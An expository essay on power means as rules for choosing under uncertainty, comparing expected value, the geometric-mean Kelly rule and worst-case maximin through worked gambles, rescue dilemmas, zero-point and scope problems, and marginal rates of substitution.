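# Power means over uncertain futures: the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum as rules of choice

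## What it means to average over possible futures

A power mean, also called a generalised mean or Hölder mean, is an average with an adjustable exponent. Applied to an uncertain choice, it combines the values of an option's possible outcomes into one number, so that a person can compare options. The exponent determines how far a good outcome in one future can make up for a bad outcome in another. Several well-known rules of choice differ only in this exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, which corresponds to maximising expected value. An exponent of 0 gives the geometric mean, which corresponds to the Kelly rule used by gamblers and investors. As the exponent approaches minus infinity, the mean approaches the smallest value, which corresponds to judging each option by its worst case.

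Here, an option is a list of futures, the mutually exclusive ways things may turn out after the choice. Each future has a probability and a number for how well things go in it. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) defines a gamble similarly, as a set of possible changes in wealth with their probabilities. The numbers can also measure things other than money, and *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics* (Harwood) applies the same method to lives saved. They must be positive, at least to begin with, so a power mean is applied to what a person ends up with rather than to gains and losses.

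Two lists of outcomes are hard to rank directly, so the usual method is to find the sure outcome that would be exactly as good as each list. This is the option's certainty equivalent, and it can differ from the expected value. Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954, describes a very poor man who obtains a lottery ticket that pays twenty thousand ducats or nothing, with equal probability. The expected value is ten thousand ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man could reasonably sell the ticket for nine thousand and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price, which means the same ticket has a different certainty equivalent for each of them.

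### The formula and its limits

To find the power mean of an option, raise each outcome to the exponent p, take the probability-weighted average of the results, and then take the p-th root. With outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities π₁ to πₙ:

Mₚ = (π₁x₁ᵖ + π₂x₂ᵖ + … + πₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The root at the end puts the mean in the same units as the outcomes. If an option yields the same x in every future, its mean is x whatever the exponent, so Mₚ can serve directly as a certainty equivalent. Doubling every outcome also doubles the mean. Other averages are built the same way with another function in place of the power, but *On the homogenization of means* (2018) recalls a known theorem that only the power means scale like this.

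At p = 0 the formula breaks down, since it asks for the power 1/0. The value there has to come from a limit, and *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has the derivation in full. Start from the logarithm of the mean, which is ln(π₁x₁ᵖ + … + πₙxₙᵖ) divided by p. As p shrinks, every xᵖ tends to 1, the weighted sum tends to 1 and its logarithm tends to 0, so the fraction heads for 0/0. L'Hôpital's rule replaces the top and the bottom by their derivatives with respect to p. The bottom becomes 1. The top becomes the sum of the terms πᵢxᵢᵖ ln xᵢ divided by the sum of the terms πᵢxᵢᵖ, and as p reaches 0 this settles at π₁ ln x₁ + … + πₙ ln xₙ. So the logarithm of the mean is the average of the logarithms. Undoing the logarithm gives

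M₀ = x₁^π₁ · x₂^π₂ · … · xₙ^πₙ

which is the geometric mean, each outcome entering the product with its probability as its power. A rougher way to see it is that xᵖ is close to 1 + p ln x when p is tiny, so averaging the powers comes to much the same thing as averaging the logarithms.

When the exponent p is far below zero, the worst outcome makes up nearly the whole sum, because a large negative exponent turns small outcomes into very large numbers. For example, 0.6 raised to the power −10 is about 165, while 1.5 raised to the same power is about 0.017. Let m be the smallest outcome with a positive probability, and let π be that probability. For any negative p, the mean is at least m and at most m times π^(1/p). As p goes to minus infinity, 1/p goes to 0 and π^(1/p) goes to 1, so the mean converges to m. This happens however small π is, but a smaller π slows the approach. If the worst future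 has a probability of one in a million, the factor π^(1/p) is still about 4 at p = −10 and about 1.15 at p = −100. The probabilities therefore matter at every finite exponent, but in the limit it matters only whether each one is zero.

An outcome of zero in one future only lowers the mean when p is positive, but it makes the mean zero when p is zero or negative, provided that future has any positive probability. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical book with a section on power means, notes that means of order zero and below are therefore not continuous in the probabilities. For example, an option that yields 1 for certain has a geometric mean of 1, but adding a one-in-a-billion chance of 0 reduces that mean to 0.

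Between the two ends, a higher exponent p never lowers the mean, and it strictly raises the mean whenever the outcomes differ. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) states this as a theorem. For positive exponents p < q, raising a number to the power q/p is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the powers is at least the power of the average. Applying this to the numbers xᵖ and taking the q-th root of both sides gives the inequality between the two means. *Properties of distance spaces with power triangle inequalities* (2016) proves the general case by a similar argument and gives the chain from the minimum through the harmonic mean (p = −1), the geometric mean and the arithmetic mean to the maximum.

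### A coin that pays 1.5 or 0.6

A gamble from Peters and Gell-Mann is simple enough to test with every rule. A person has 1 dollar and may toss a fair coin. Heads turns the dollar into 1.50, tails into 0.60. Someone who keeps betting everything they have loses about 5 per cent a round in the long run, even though the expected value rises by 5 per cent a round. For this reason, *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) calls the gamble the canonical example of "ergodicity economics", a programme that judges gambles by what happens to one person over time. Even for a single toss, power means with different exponents give the gamble different values.

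At p = 1 the coin is worth the plain average of 1.5 and 0.6, which is 1.05. At p = 0 it is worth the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or about 0.949. At p = −1 the reciprocals are 0.667 and 1.667, their average is 1.167, and the coin is worth the reciprocal of that, or about 0.857.

| Exponent p | Mean | Certainty equivalent of the coin | Compared with keeping 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | 1.05 | accept |
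| about 0.51 | no common name | 1.00 | indifferent |
| 0 | geometric | 0.949 | refuse |
| −1 | harmonic | 0.857 | refuse |
| −10 | no common name | 0.643 | refuse |
| −∞ | minimum | 0.6 | refuse |

Because the mean rises steadily with p, it crosses 1 only once, at an exponent of about 0.51. People should take the toss if their exponent is higher than this and decline it if it is lower. The choice is close at p = 0.5, where the coin is worth 0.9993, slightly less than the dollar. Multiplying every outcome by the same amount multiplies the mean by that amount too, so the choice is the same for a person with 100 dollars or 100,000, provided that the toss multiplies everything they have.

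Harwood points out that whenever the geometric mean favours a gamble over a sure outcome, the arithmetic mean does too. The converse fails for this coin, which the arithmetic mean favours but the geometric mean does not. The same is true of any two exponents, where the higher one corresponds to the arithmetic mean. It does not extend to a choice between two gambles, because raising the exponent raises both certainty equivalents and either may rise faster.

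Peters and Gell-Mann would object to stopping at one toss. They regard a gamble outside time as ill-conceived because its outcome affects which gambles a person can take afterwards, and they consider the problem underspecified until someone says how the gamble repeats. That is a fair description of what is missing. The table shows conflicting verdicts on a coin whose outcomes and probabilities are fully described, so the choice must also depend on something else. They propose using the way wealth evolves. A power mean uses an exponent instead, which then needs its own justification.

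The exponent also determines how a gambler should divide her stake. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) studies a gambler who spreads all her money across the horses in a race to maximise the logarithm of a power mean of what she gets back. Suppose there are two horses, each paying 2 for every 1 staked, and the first wins with probability 0.6. At an exponent of minus infinity, she puts half her money on each horse and gets back exactly her stake whichever wins. The share on the favourite is 55 per cent at −1, 60 per cent at 0, which matches its probability of winning, and 69 per cent at 0.5. From 1 upwards, she puts everything on the favourite and has a 40 per cent chance of losing it all.

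### The link with expected utility

Most of the literature on choice under uncertainty uses expected utility rather than power means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by the sum of their outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. It accommodates caution because utility need not grow in proportion to the outcome. If each further ducat adds less utility than the one before, a gamble has a lower expected utility than a sure payment of its expected value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function, but their theorem does not determine the shape of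 that function.

Maximising a power mean amounts to maximising expected utility with a utility function of a particular shape. When p is positive, taking the final root preserves the order of the options, so ranking by Mₚ is the same as ranking by the expectation of xᵖ. When p is negative, the root reverses the order, and dividing by p reverses it back. Ranking by the power mean is therefore the same as ranking by the expectation of xᵖ/p for every finite p other than 0, and by the expectation of ln x at p = 0. For the coin at p = −1, keeping the dollar has a utility of −1 and tossing has an expected utility of −1.167, so the toss is refused, as in the table. Two people who make all the same choices can describe them differently, one as maximising the geometric mean of money and the other as maximising the expectation of its logarithm.

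Economists usually write the same utility functions with a different letter, as (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), and use the logarithm when γ = 1. *Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) shows that the relative risk aversion of this function, which measures how sharply utility bends in proportion to the outcome, equals γ at every level of x. Since γ = 1 − p, relative risk aversion is 0 for expected value, 1 for the Kelly rule and 2 for the harmonic mean. The exponent is also commonly translated into an elasticity of substitution between futures, which equals 1/γ. The correspondence with expected utility fails when p is minus infinity. A ranking by the minimum doesn't change when the worst future becomes more or less likely, unless its probability falls to zero, and no utility function has an expectation that behaves like this.

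### Where the rules came from

When Bernoulli wrote, the accepted measure of a gamble was its expected value. He proposed averaging the utilities of the outcomes instead, then finding the profit that corresponds to that average, which is now called the certainty equivalent. He also hypothesized that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. Summing such gains produces a logarithm, which leads to the geometric mean. Bernoulli's rule is therefore to add each possible gain to the existing fortune, take the geometric mean of the totals, and subtract the existing fortune. If a man with 100 ducats stakes 50 on a fair, even bet, he will have either 50 or 150. The geometric mean is a little under 87, so by Bernoulli's reckoning the bet costs him more than 13 ducats. The same bet costs a man with 200 ducats a little more than 6.

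Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, arrived at the same mean while working on communication theory. His gambler receives tips over a noisy wire and maximises the expected logarithm of his capital at every bet. Kelly explicitly attributed this rule to repeated betting with reinvested winnings, not to the value the gambler attached to money, and said that a gambler who could not reinvest should maximise expected value. Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, lists Bernoulli among the rule's originators and credits Kelly and the mathematician Leo Breiman with the results that set logarithmic utility apart from other utilities as a guide to investment. The geometric mean has therefore had two separate defences from early on, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

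The worst-case rule has a different origin. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considers an experimenter who must make a decision without knowing which probability distribution generates the data. Each decision procedure has an expected loss under each candidate distribution, and Wald's minimax solution is the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. For gains instead of losses, the rule becomes maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, names the whole paradigm after Wald. Wald dated the idea to his 1939 paper, though MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, reports some disagreement about how much it owed to von Neumann's 1928 work on games. Wald himself compared the problem to a game with Nature as the opponent. He conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, but thought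 it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did.

Wald's main reason was more modest. He thought a minimax solution sensible when prior probabilities for the candidate distributions do not exist or are unknown. The power mean, by contrast, uses known probabilities, and they stop affecting the result only as the exponent goes to minus infinity and the mean approaches the minimum. Anyone who has usable probabilities and still wants the minimum will therefore need a different argument from Wald's.

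## Choosing the quantity, its zero and its scope

Before picking an exponent, a person has to decide what the numbers in each future measure. Suppose a ticket pays one cent or 100 dollars at equal odds. The geometric mean of the two prizes is the square root of 0.01 × 100, which is 1 dollar. But if someone with 1,000 dollars in savings counts her savings plus the prize, the two totals are 1,000.01 and 1,100 dollars. Their geometric mean is about 1,049 dollars, so the ticket is worth about 49 dollars to her. The arithmetic mean gives about 50 dollars for the ticket either way.

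Averaging the prizes alone can lose a person a lot of money. If she sold a hundred such tickets for a dollar each, she would receive 100 dollars for tickets that would probably have paid her around 5,000. Bernoulli and Kelly both avoided this by averaging what a person has after the bet.

What belongs in the total is less obvious. Suppose a woman can put her 1,000 dollars of savings once on the coin that multiplies a stake by 1.5 or 0.6. If she counts only the savings, she should refuse by the geometric mean, as before. If she also counts the 10,000 dollars she will earn this year, her possible totals are 11,500 and 10,600 dollars. Their geometric mean is about 11,041, more than the 11,000 she would have without the bet, so she should accept. The answer changes at a total of 2,000 dollars, where the possible outcomes are 2,500 and 1,600 and their geometric mean is 2,000. Kelly's argument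 from reinvestment is a reason to leave the salary out unless she would bet that too, while Bernoulli's is a reason to count whatever she will have to live on.

### What a constant does to the ranking

Adding the same amount c to every outcome of an option raises its arithmetic mean by exactly c, because the probabilities sum to 1. If every option gets the same c, their order cannot change. The same goes for the minimum. At the exponents in between, the effect depends on how large the stakes are compared with the total. When they are small, the certainty equivalent of a total w plus an uncertain gain is roughly

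w + μ − (1 − p)σ²/(2w)

where μ is the expected gain and σ² is its variance. For the ticket and 1,000 dollars of savings at p = 0, this comes within ten cents of the exact figure. The deduction for risk shrinks as w grows, so at any finite exponent a large enough constant brings the ranking close to the arithmetic one. Harwood derives the geometric case from a first-order approximation: when the possible gains and losses are small relative to the starting amount, the condition for accepting a gamble reduces to a positive expected gain.

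### Lives at risk or everyone alive

The same thing happens with lives, where the total is harder to choose. In a case that Harwood adapts from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, 1,000 people will die unless someone acts. One option saves one randomly chosen person for certain. The other has a 1 per cent chance of saving all 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. A second version adds a million people on the same planet whom neither option affects.

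In Harwood's other case, the last two million inhabitants of a planet flee in two fleets of a million each, which lose contact with each other. Debris then cripples half of one fleet, putting 500,000 people at risk. The captain can save 40,000 of them for certain, or attempt a rescue that has a 10 per cent chance of saving all 500,000 and otherwise saves none. He doesn't know whether the other fleet still exists.

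| Case | Who counts | Sure option | Gamble, arithmetic mean | Gamble, geometric mean | Higher geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | the 1,000 at risk | 1 | 10 | 0 | sure option |
| Rescue | everyone on the planet | 1,000,001 | 1,000,010 | about 1,000,010 | gamble |
| Captain | his own fleet | 540,000 | 550,000 | about 536,000 | sure option |
| Captain | both fleets, if the other survives | 1,540,000 | 1,550,000 | about 1,544,000 | gamble |

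The arithmetic mean is higher for the gamble in every row. The ranking by geometric mean reverses in both cases, although the extra people neither gain nor lose anything.

In the rescue case the narrow count favours the sure option, but the people at risk would vote for the gamble, which raises each person's chance of survival from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. Harwood accepts this as an important criticism of geometric averaging in such situations, and attributes it to the special weight on an outcome of zero, which makes sense for the extinction of a whole population but not for the loss of a small part of one. That is a good reason to count everyone. The sure rescue still has the higher geometric mean when the count includes 26 unaffected people, but adding one more is enough to give the gamble the higher mean.

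For the captain, gambling becomes the better choice when about 322,000 people are alive in the other fleet. He can't find out how many are, so Harwood suggests that he also average geometrically over his beliefs about the fleet's fate. If he thinks it is either intact or completely lost, he should gamble when he puts the chance that it is intact above roughly 76 per cent. His decision about his own passengers then depends on how much debris he thinks lies along a route many light years away.

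### Should unaffected people make a difference?

The captain violates a principle that philosophers call background independence, under which adding the same outcome to two options never changes which is better. The best-known argument for something like it comes from population ethics. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Derek Parfit, who credited the point to Jefferson McMahan, objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". Harwood concedes that geometric averaging is open to the same objection, applied to astrobiology. If distant aliens have moral value, their existence could decide a choice that affects only people on Earth.

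Harwood still defends letting the background affect the choice. A conservationist protecting a colony of rare parrots may reasonably change her plans if someone discovers a second large colony hundreds of miles away. Likewise, people might reasonably become more careful if an oracle told them that humanity was alone in the universe, and might take more risks if it told them of many similar civilisations. Someone who maximises the expected number of lives would have to ignore what the oracle said.

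These examples are persuasive, but they may support something narrower than geometric averaging. The conservationist presumably cares about the survival of the species as well as the number of birds. If she gave survival its own value and maximised expected value, the second colony could still affect her choice. The oracle's answer matters for a similar reason, because people learn from it whether their extinction would end all intelligent life. Neither reason applies to the captain, since at least half a million people survive whichever option he takes. The distant fleet changes his choice anyway, so somebody who shares the intuition about the oracle can still find his reasoning strange.

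Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, separates two principles of background independence, one for sure outcomes and one for risky options. A geometric averager who ranks sure outcomes by the number of people alive satisfies the first but violates the second, under which adding any third option, itself possibly risky, to both sides never changes the ranking. Wilkinson also sets out a proof by Jeffrey Russell that this second principle cannot hold without exception. The proof uses a game that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without limit. Option H gives the game if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and option T gives it on tails, so the two are equally good. If H is added to both, H plus H pays double the game on heads and nothing on tails, while T plus H pays the ordinary game whichever way the coin lands. Both have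 the same chances of paying 4, 8, 16 and so on, but H plus H has a one-half chance of paying nothing where T plus H has a one-half chance of paying 2. T plus H must therefore be better, even though H and T were equally good before H was added to each.

This helps a geometric averager less than it might seem to. The proof works only if prizes have no upper limit and the background is itself a gamble, but the captain's choice changes even between two backgrounds that are each known for certain. Wilkinson thinks a carefully restricted form of the Egyptology argument survives Russell's proof.

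In practice, a wide scope may remove most of the disagreement. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a related result about populations. If enough people exist whom a choice doesn't affect, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a theory that adds up how far each person's welfare lies above the average of those unaffected people. Various egalitarian theories also converge on additive ones. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which includes past people and animals, is at least substantially larger than the present human population. Their theorems are about adding up people rather than averaging over futures, and how large the background must be depends on the options being compared. But the approximation above has the same consequence. In the rescue case with a million bystanders, the exponent would have to fall to about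 −10,000 before the sure rescue came first. Anyone who counts everybody is therefore close to maximising expected value in ordinary decisions, with any finite exponent of normal size. The exponent matters mainly when a large share of the total is at stake.

### Resources or welfare

A power mean can also average what people have, such as money, or their welfare, meaning how well their lives go. The same exponent can rank options differently in the two cases, so an exponent is incomplete unless its quantity is stated. For example, if welfare is the square root of money, a power mean of welfare with exponent 0.5 ranks options exactly as a power mean of money with exponent 0.25 does. In general, if welfare is money raised to the power a, an exponent of p for welfare is equivalent to an exponent of a × p for money.

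Harwood warns against treating the choice of quantity and the choice of mean as a single choice. Someone who believes that welfare grows with the logarithm of wealth still has to decide how to average welfare. If she maximises its arithmetic mean, she also maximises the geometric mean of wealth. Using the geometric mean of welfare instead adds further caution, because the logarithm already allows for the declining value of money.

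The second layer also depends on where the logarithm reaches zero. Suppose someone has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 or 1,000,000 dollars. The geometric mean of the money is 100,000 dollars. If welfare is the base-10 logarithm of dollars, the two outcomes score 4 and 6, and the geometric mean of these scores corresponds to about 79,200 dollars. Counting the same money in cents makes the scores 6 and 8 and raises the answer to about 84,800 dollars. Counting it in thousands of dollars lowers the answer to about 54,000 dollars. The gamble is the same in each case, but changing the unit moves the point that scores zero from one dollar to one cent or to a thousand dollars.

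### Outcomes below zero

When p is below 1, a power mean compares outcomes by their ratios, and a ratio makes sense only if zero marks a real absence of the thing measured. Twenty people are twice as many as ten, but 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Negative outcomes make the trouble visible. The geometric mean of −5 and 3 at equal odds is the square root of −15, which is not a real number. Two bad outcomes of −2 and −8 have a product of 16 and would get a geometric mean of 4. The harmonic mean of −1 and 2 does exist, but it is −4, which is worse than either outcome. (An outcome at exactly zero raises a separate problem, which is about ruin.)

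*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) gives two conditions for judging how a group of people fares. Moving one person's zero never changes a ranking by the sum of utilities, and changing one person's unit never changes a ranking by their product. The same applies to futures in place of people, provided that their probabilities don't depend on the choice. The arithmetic mean then requires a common unit but allows a different zero in each future, while the geometric mean requires a common zero but allows different units. If all prices double in one future, someone using the geometric mean can count dollars without correcting for it and still rank her options correctly, but leaving out a debt would shift the zero and could change the ranking.

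Welfare rarely comes with a suitable zero. The utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem don't supply one, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the preferences they represent. One could set zero at a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, but then lives of suffering fall below it. One could instead set zero at the worst possible outcome, roughly as Harwood does for gambles with bounded utility, where the minimum is 0. This requires that a worst possible outcome exists. A single life might have one, though it's hard to say what it is. If total suffering grows with the number of sufferers, a world may have none, since one more miserable life always lowers total welfare.

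### Shifting the scale or setting a floor

The usual fix is to add a constant that makes every outcome positive. The table shows how much the choice of constant matters when comparing 10 units of welfare for certain with a gamble that has equal chances of −5 and 40 units, where 0 is a neutral life. It gives the gamble's geometric certainty equivalent for different positions of the new zero, converted back to the original scale.

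| New zero at | Outcomes counted from there | Certainty equivalent | Compared with a sure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 and 46 | 0.8 | refuse |
| −10 | 5 and 50 | 5.8 | refuse |
| −20 | 15 and 60 | 10.0 | indifferent |
| −100 | 95 and 140 | 15.3 | accept |
| −1,000 | 995 and 1,040 | 17.25 | accept |

With the zero just below −5, the certainty equivalent is close to the worst outcome, and as the zero moves further down it approaches the arithmetic mean of 17.5. Moving the zero can therefore produce any value between the two without changing the exponent. The harmonic mean with its zero at −50 also gives exactly 10 for this gamble, so two people can agree about the gamble while disagreeing about both the exponent and the zero. A careful argument for an exponent of 0 settles little about how to value gambles if the constant added to the outcomes is then chosen for convenience.

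Economists often use this repair when they take logarithms of earnings, adding 1 first because some people earn nothing. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that if a treatment changes the share of people at zero, its estimated average effect on this scale can take any size, depending on the unit. They also replicated recent papers in the *American Economic Review* that used a close relative of this transformation. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as when dollars become cents, changed the estimate by more than 100 per cent. Adding 1 before taking the logarithm gave similar results.

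Adding 1 to each outcome, taking the geometric mean and subtracting 1 again gives a result that depends on the unit of money. For an even chance of nothing or 100 dollars, this procedure gives 9.05 dollars when the outcomes are in dollars, 99 cents when they are in cents, and 48.81 dollars when they are in thousands of dollars. The last result is the highest because the added 1 is then 1,000 dollars, as if the person had that much in savings.

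Replacing every outcome below some floor with a small positive number is worse. In the welfare gamble, the geometric mean is 6.3 if 1 replaces the −5, but 0.63 if 0.01 does. The choice of number matters less when the bad future is unlikely. At a probability of 1 per cent, using 0.01 instead of 1 lowers the mean by only about 4.5 per cent. But at any probability, a future at −500 counts the same as one at −5, so the averager has no reason to prefer the milder one.

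Chen and Roth advise researchers who want to give more weight to gains by the poor to say directly how much a move from zero to a positive amount is worth. The same approach works for a shifted scale. At an exponent of 0, putting the zero at −20 means judging that a rise from −5 to 10 is worth as much as a rise from 10 to 40, since both double the distance from −20. People can have an opinion about that comparison even if they have none about the lowest possible level of welfare. If they have no opinion about either, they have little basis for using the geometric mean of welfare. A rule that ignores constant shifts, such as expected value, doesn't require such an opinion.

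### Checks to run on a proposed scale

1. Describe an outcome that would score zero, then look for a worse one that the choice could bring about. For wealth, this means including debts. If there is a worse one, the scale won't work for exponents below 1.

2. Try the same percentage gamble, such as an even chance of doubling or halving the total, at several levels. A power mean gives the same verdict at each of them. If the gamble seems fine at one level and reckless at another, the zero is probably in the wrong place.

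3. Change the unit and recalculate. The ranking should stay exactly as it was. If it changes, there is a fixed constant somewhere in the formula, such as the 1 that economists add to earnings.

4. Widen the scope step by step until the choice changes, and write down where that happens. It was 2,000 dollars for the coin, 27 bystanders for the rescue and 322,000 distant survivors for the captain. Then ask whether crossing that line is a good reason to choose differently.

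5. Move the zero across the whole range that seems defensible. If the preferred option changes within that range, the argument for the exponent hasn't settled the choice, and anyone presenting the result should give the zero at which it changes.

6. Fix the scope before calculating, and keep it for similar decisions. Someone who is free to count only those at risk on one day and everyone alive on the next can defend either option in both of Harwood's cases.

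## How the exponent sets the exchange rate between futures

Once a person has settled the quantity, its zero and its scope, the exponent determines how large a gain in one future must be to make up for a loss in another. Economists' standard way to work this out is to treat the same thing in two futures as two goods. Kenneth Arrow introduced this method in 1953, and Gérard Debreu developed it later in the decade. In an example from *The State-Preference Approach*, ice cream when it rains is a different commodity from ice cream when it is sunny, and can have a different price. An uncertain option then resembles a basket of goods, and the theory of how people trade apples for oranges applies to it.

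The analogy with trading apples for oranges is imperfect because a person can eat both fruits, but only one future happens. A trade between futures therefore has to be made beforehand, through a bet, an insurance policy or a choice between plans. The exchange rate describes what a person would accept at that point.

### The marginal rate of substitution

Take two futures with probabilities π₁ and π₂ and outcomes x₁ and x₂. Ranking by the power mean amounts to ranking by the expectation of xᵖ/p, so a small gain in future 1 adds π₁x₁^(p−1) for each unit, and a small loss in future 2 subtracts π₂x₂^(p−1) for each unit. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of units in future 2 that a person would give up for one more unit in future 1. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution:

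MRS = (π₁/π₂) · (x₂/x₁)^(1−p)

The logarithm gives the same formula at p = 0. The first factor makes a unit worth more in a more likely future. The second factor makes a unit worth more in the future where the person has less, and the exponent determines how much more.

The coin that turns a dollar into $1.50 on heads or $0.60 on tails leaves 2.5 times as much after heads as after tails. At p = 1, an extra cent after tails is worth one cent after heads. It is worth 1.58 cents at p = 0.5, 2.5 cents at p = 0, 6.25 cents at p = −1 and about $238 at p = −10.

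If both outcomes are equal, the second factor is 1 whatever the exponent, and the rate is the ratio of the probabilities. People with finite exponents who start from a sure position therefore agree about very small bets. They all accept a favourable bet if the stake is small enough, though those with exponents below 1 refuse every fair bet. Someone who uses the minimum refuses both favourable and fair bets.

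Multiplying each probability by x^(p−1) and rescaling the results to sum to 1 also shows the effect. For small changes, a person chooses as if maximising expected value with these adjusted probabilities, which are called risk-neutral probabilities in finance. Pennacchi uses them to value assets in *Consumption-Savings Decisions and State Pricing*. For someone holding the coin gamble, the adjusted probability of tails is 50 per cent at p = 1, 61 per cent at 0.5, 71 per cent at 0 and 86 per cent at −1.

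An observer who sees only a few small trades may therefore mistake caution for pessimism. A person may also value the same thing more in one future than in another, as with an umbrella in the rain. *The State-Preference Approach* points out that someone with equal amounts in two futures might trade them at an uneven rate for this reason or because she thinks one future is likelier. The formula above assumes that the same amount is equally valuable in every future, so anyone who infers an exponent from real trades has to know the person's probabilities and be confident that the outcomes are measured in something that fits this assumption.

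### The shape of the indifference curves

On a graph with the outcome in future 1 along the bottom and the outcome in future 2 up the side, an indifference curve joins all the pairs that have the same power mean. At p = 1 the curves are straight lines with a slope of −π₁/π₂. The two outcomes are perfect substitutes, so the person trades them at the same rate however little she has of either. At p = 0 each curve consists of the pairs for which x₁^π₁ · x₂^π₂ is constant, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas form. These curves approach the axes but never touch them. At p = −∞ each curve is a right angle with its corner where the two outcomes are equal, because increasing only the better outcome doesn't raise the minimum.

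The cases in between differ mainly near the axes. For exponents between 0 and 1, the curves meet the axes, so a large enough gain in one future can compensate even for a total loss in the other. For negative exponents, the curves stay at least a fixed distance from the axes, so no gain in one future can compensate for some partial losses in the other.

All the curves through a given sure outcome have the same slope there, but those for lower exponents bend more sharply. The set of gambles that a person prefers to the sure outcome at one exponent therefore lies inside the set for any higher exponent. *The State-Preference Approach* describes how Menachem Yaari used this nesting to define greater risk aversion in 1969. His definition requires only the gambles that each person would accept, not a utility function.

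### How much gain makes up for a loss

Most decisions involve larger changes than the marginal rate describes. Suppose that two futures are equally likely and that a person receives 1 in each. If one outcome falls to 0.5, the other must rise to y to restore the mean to 1, so ½ · 0.5ᵖ + ½ · yᵖ = 1, or yᵖ = 2 − 0.5ᵖ. At p = 0.5 the right-hand side is 1.293, so y is about 1.67. At p = 0 the product of the outcomes must stay at 1, so the better outcome has to double.

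| Exponent p | Needed if one future falls to 0.9 | Needed if it falls to 0.5 | Needed if it falls to 0.25 | Falls that no gain can offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.50 | 1.75 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.105 | 1.67 | 2.25 | none |
| 0 | 1.111 | 2.00 | 4.00 | only to 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.118 | 2.91 | no gain is enough | to 0.25 or below |
| −1 | 1.125 | no gain is enough | no gain is enough | to 0.5 or below |
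| −10 | no gain is enough | no gain is enough | no gain is enough | to 0.933 or below |
| −∞ | no gain is enough | no gain is enough | no gain is enough | any fall |

Exponents from 1 to −1 require nearly the same compensation for a loss of a tenth. For a loss of half, an exponent of 1 requires a gain of 50 per cent, while at −1 no gain is large enough. Two people who have always agreed about modest risks may therefore disagree completely about a large one.

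The last column follows from a general limit. Suppose that a future with probability π falls to x and that the outcomes in all the other futures rise without bound. When p is negative, the powers of those other outcomes shrink towards zero, so only πxᵖ remains in the sum. The mean then approaches x · π^(1/p) from below but never reaches it. To restore a mean of 1, x must be greater than π^(1/|p|), so no gain elsewhere can offset a fall to π^(1/|p|) or below. (If the outcomes were unequal to begin with, the limit is this number times the original certainty equivalent.)

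At p = −1, no gain can compensate for a loss that leaves a fraction of the total no larger than the probability of the loss. A large enough gain can therefore offset a 10 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent, but not a 10 per cent chance of losing 90 per cent. At p = −2 the limit is the square root of the probability, so no gain can offset even a 1 per cent chance of losing 90 per cent. At p = −10 a one-in-a-million chance of losing three quarters of the total outweighs any gain in the other 999,999 cases.

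Utility has a ceiling when the exponent is negative. At p = −1, utility is −1/x, so going from a half to 1 raises it by 1, and going from 1 to any larger amount raises it by less than 1. Someone who uses the harmonic mean must therefore refuse an even chance of halving her wealth or multiplying it by a billion. That is hard to defend if she could still live comfortably on half her wealth. The refusal makes more sense if half would leave her destitute, but then she has probably set the zero point too low, because ordinary needs take up most of the wealth she counted.

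The ceiling does have the advantage of preventing a tiny chance of an enormous prize from dominating a decision. At p = −1 a person would never give up more than a millionth of what she has for a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, whatever its size. At p = 1 she would give up half of what she has if the prize were large enough.

### Buying outcomes at a price

When people can buy and sell outcomes in advance, the exponent also determines how strongly they respond to prices. The simplest thing to buy is a claim that pays 1 in one future and nothing in any other. Pennacchi calls this an elementary, or Arrow-Debreu, security. Let q₁ and q₂ be the prices of such claims in two futures. A person with a fixed budget does best by adjusting her purchases until her marginal rate of substitution equals the ratio of the prices. Setting the two equal and solving for the outcomes gives

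x₁/x₂ = [(π₁/π₂) / (q₁/q₂)]^(1/(1−p))

The power on the right, 1/(1 − p), is the elasticity of substitution. If claims on future 1 become 1 per cent cheaper relative to claims on future 2, the ratio of her holdings in future 1 to those in future 2 rises by about 2 per cent at p = 0.5, 1 per cent at p = 0 and half a per cent at p = −1, and does not change at minus infinity.

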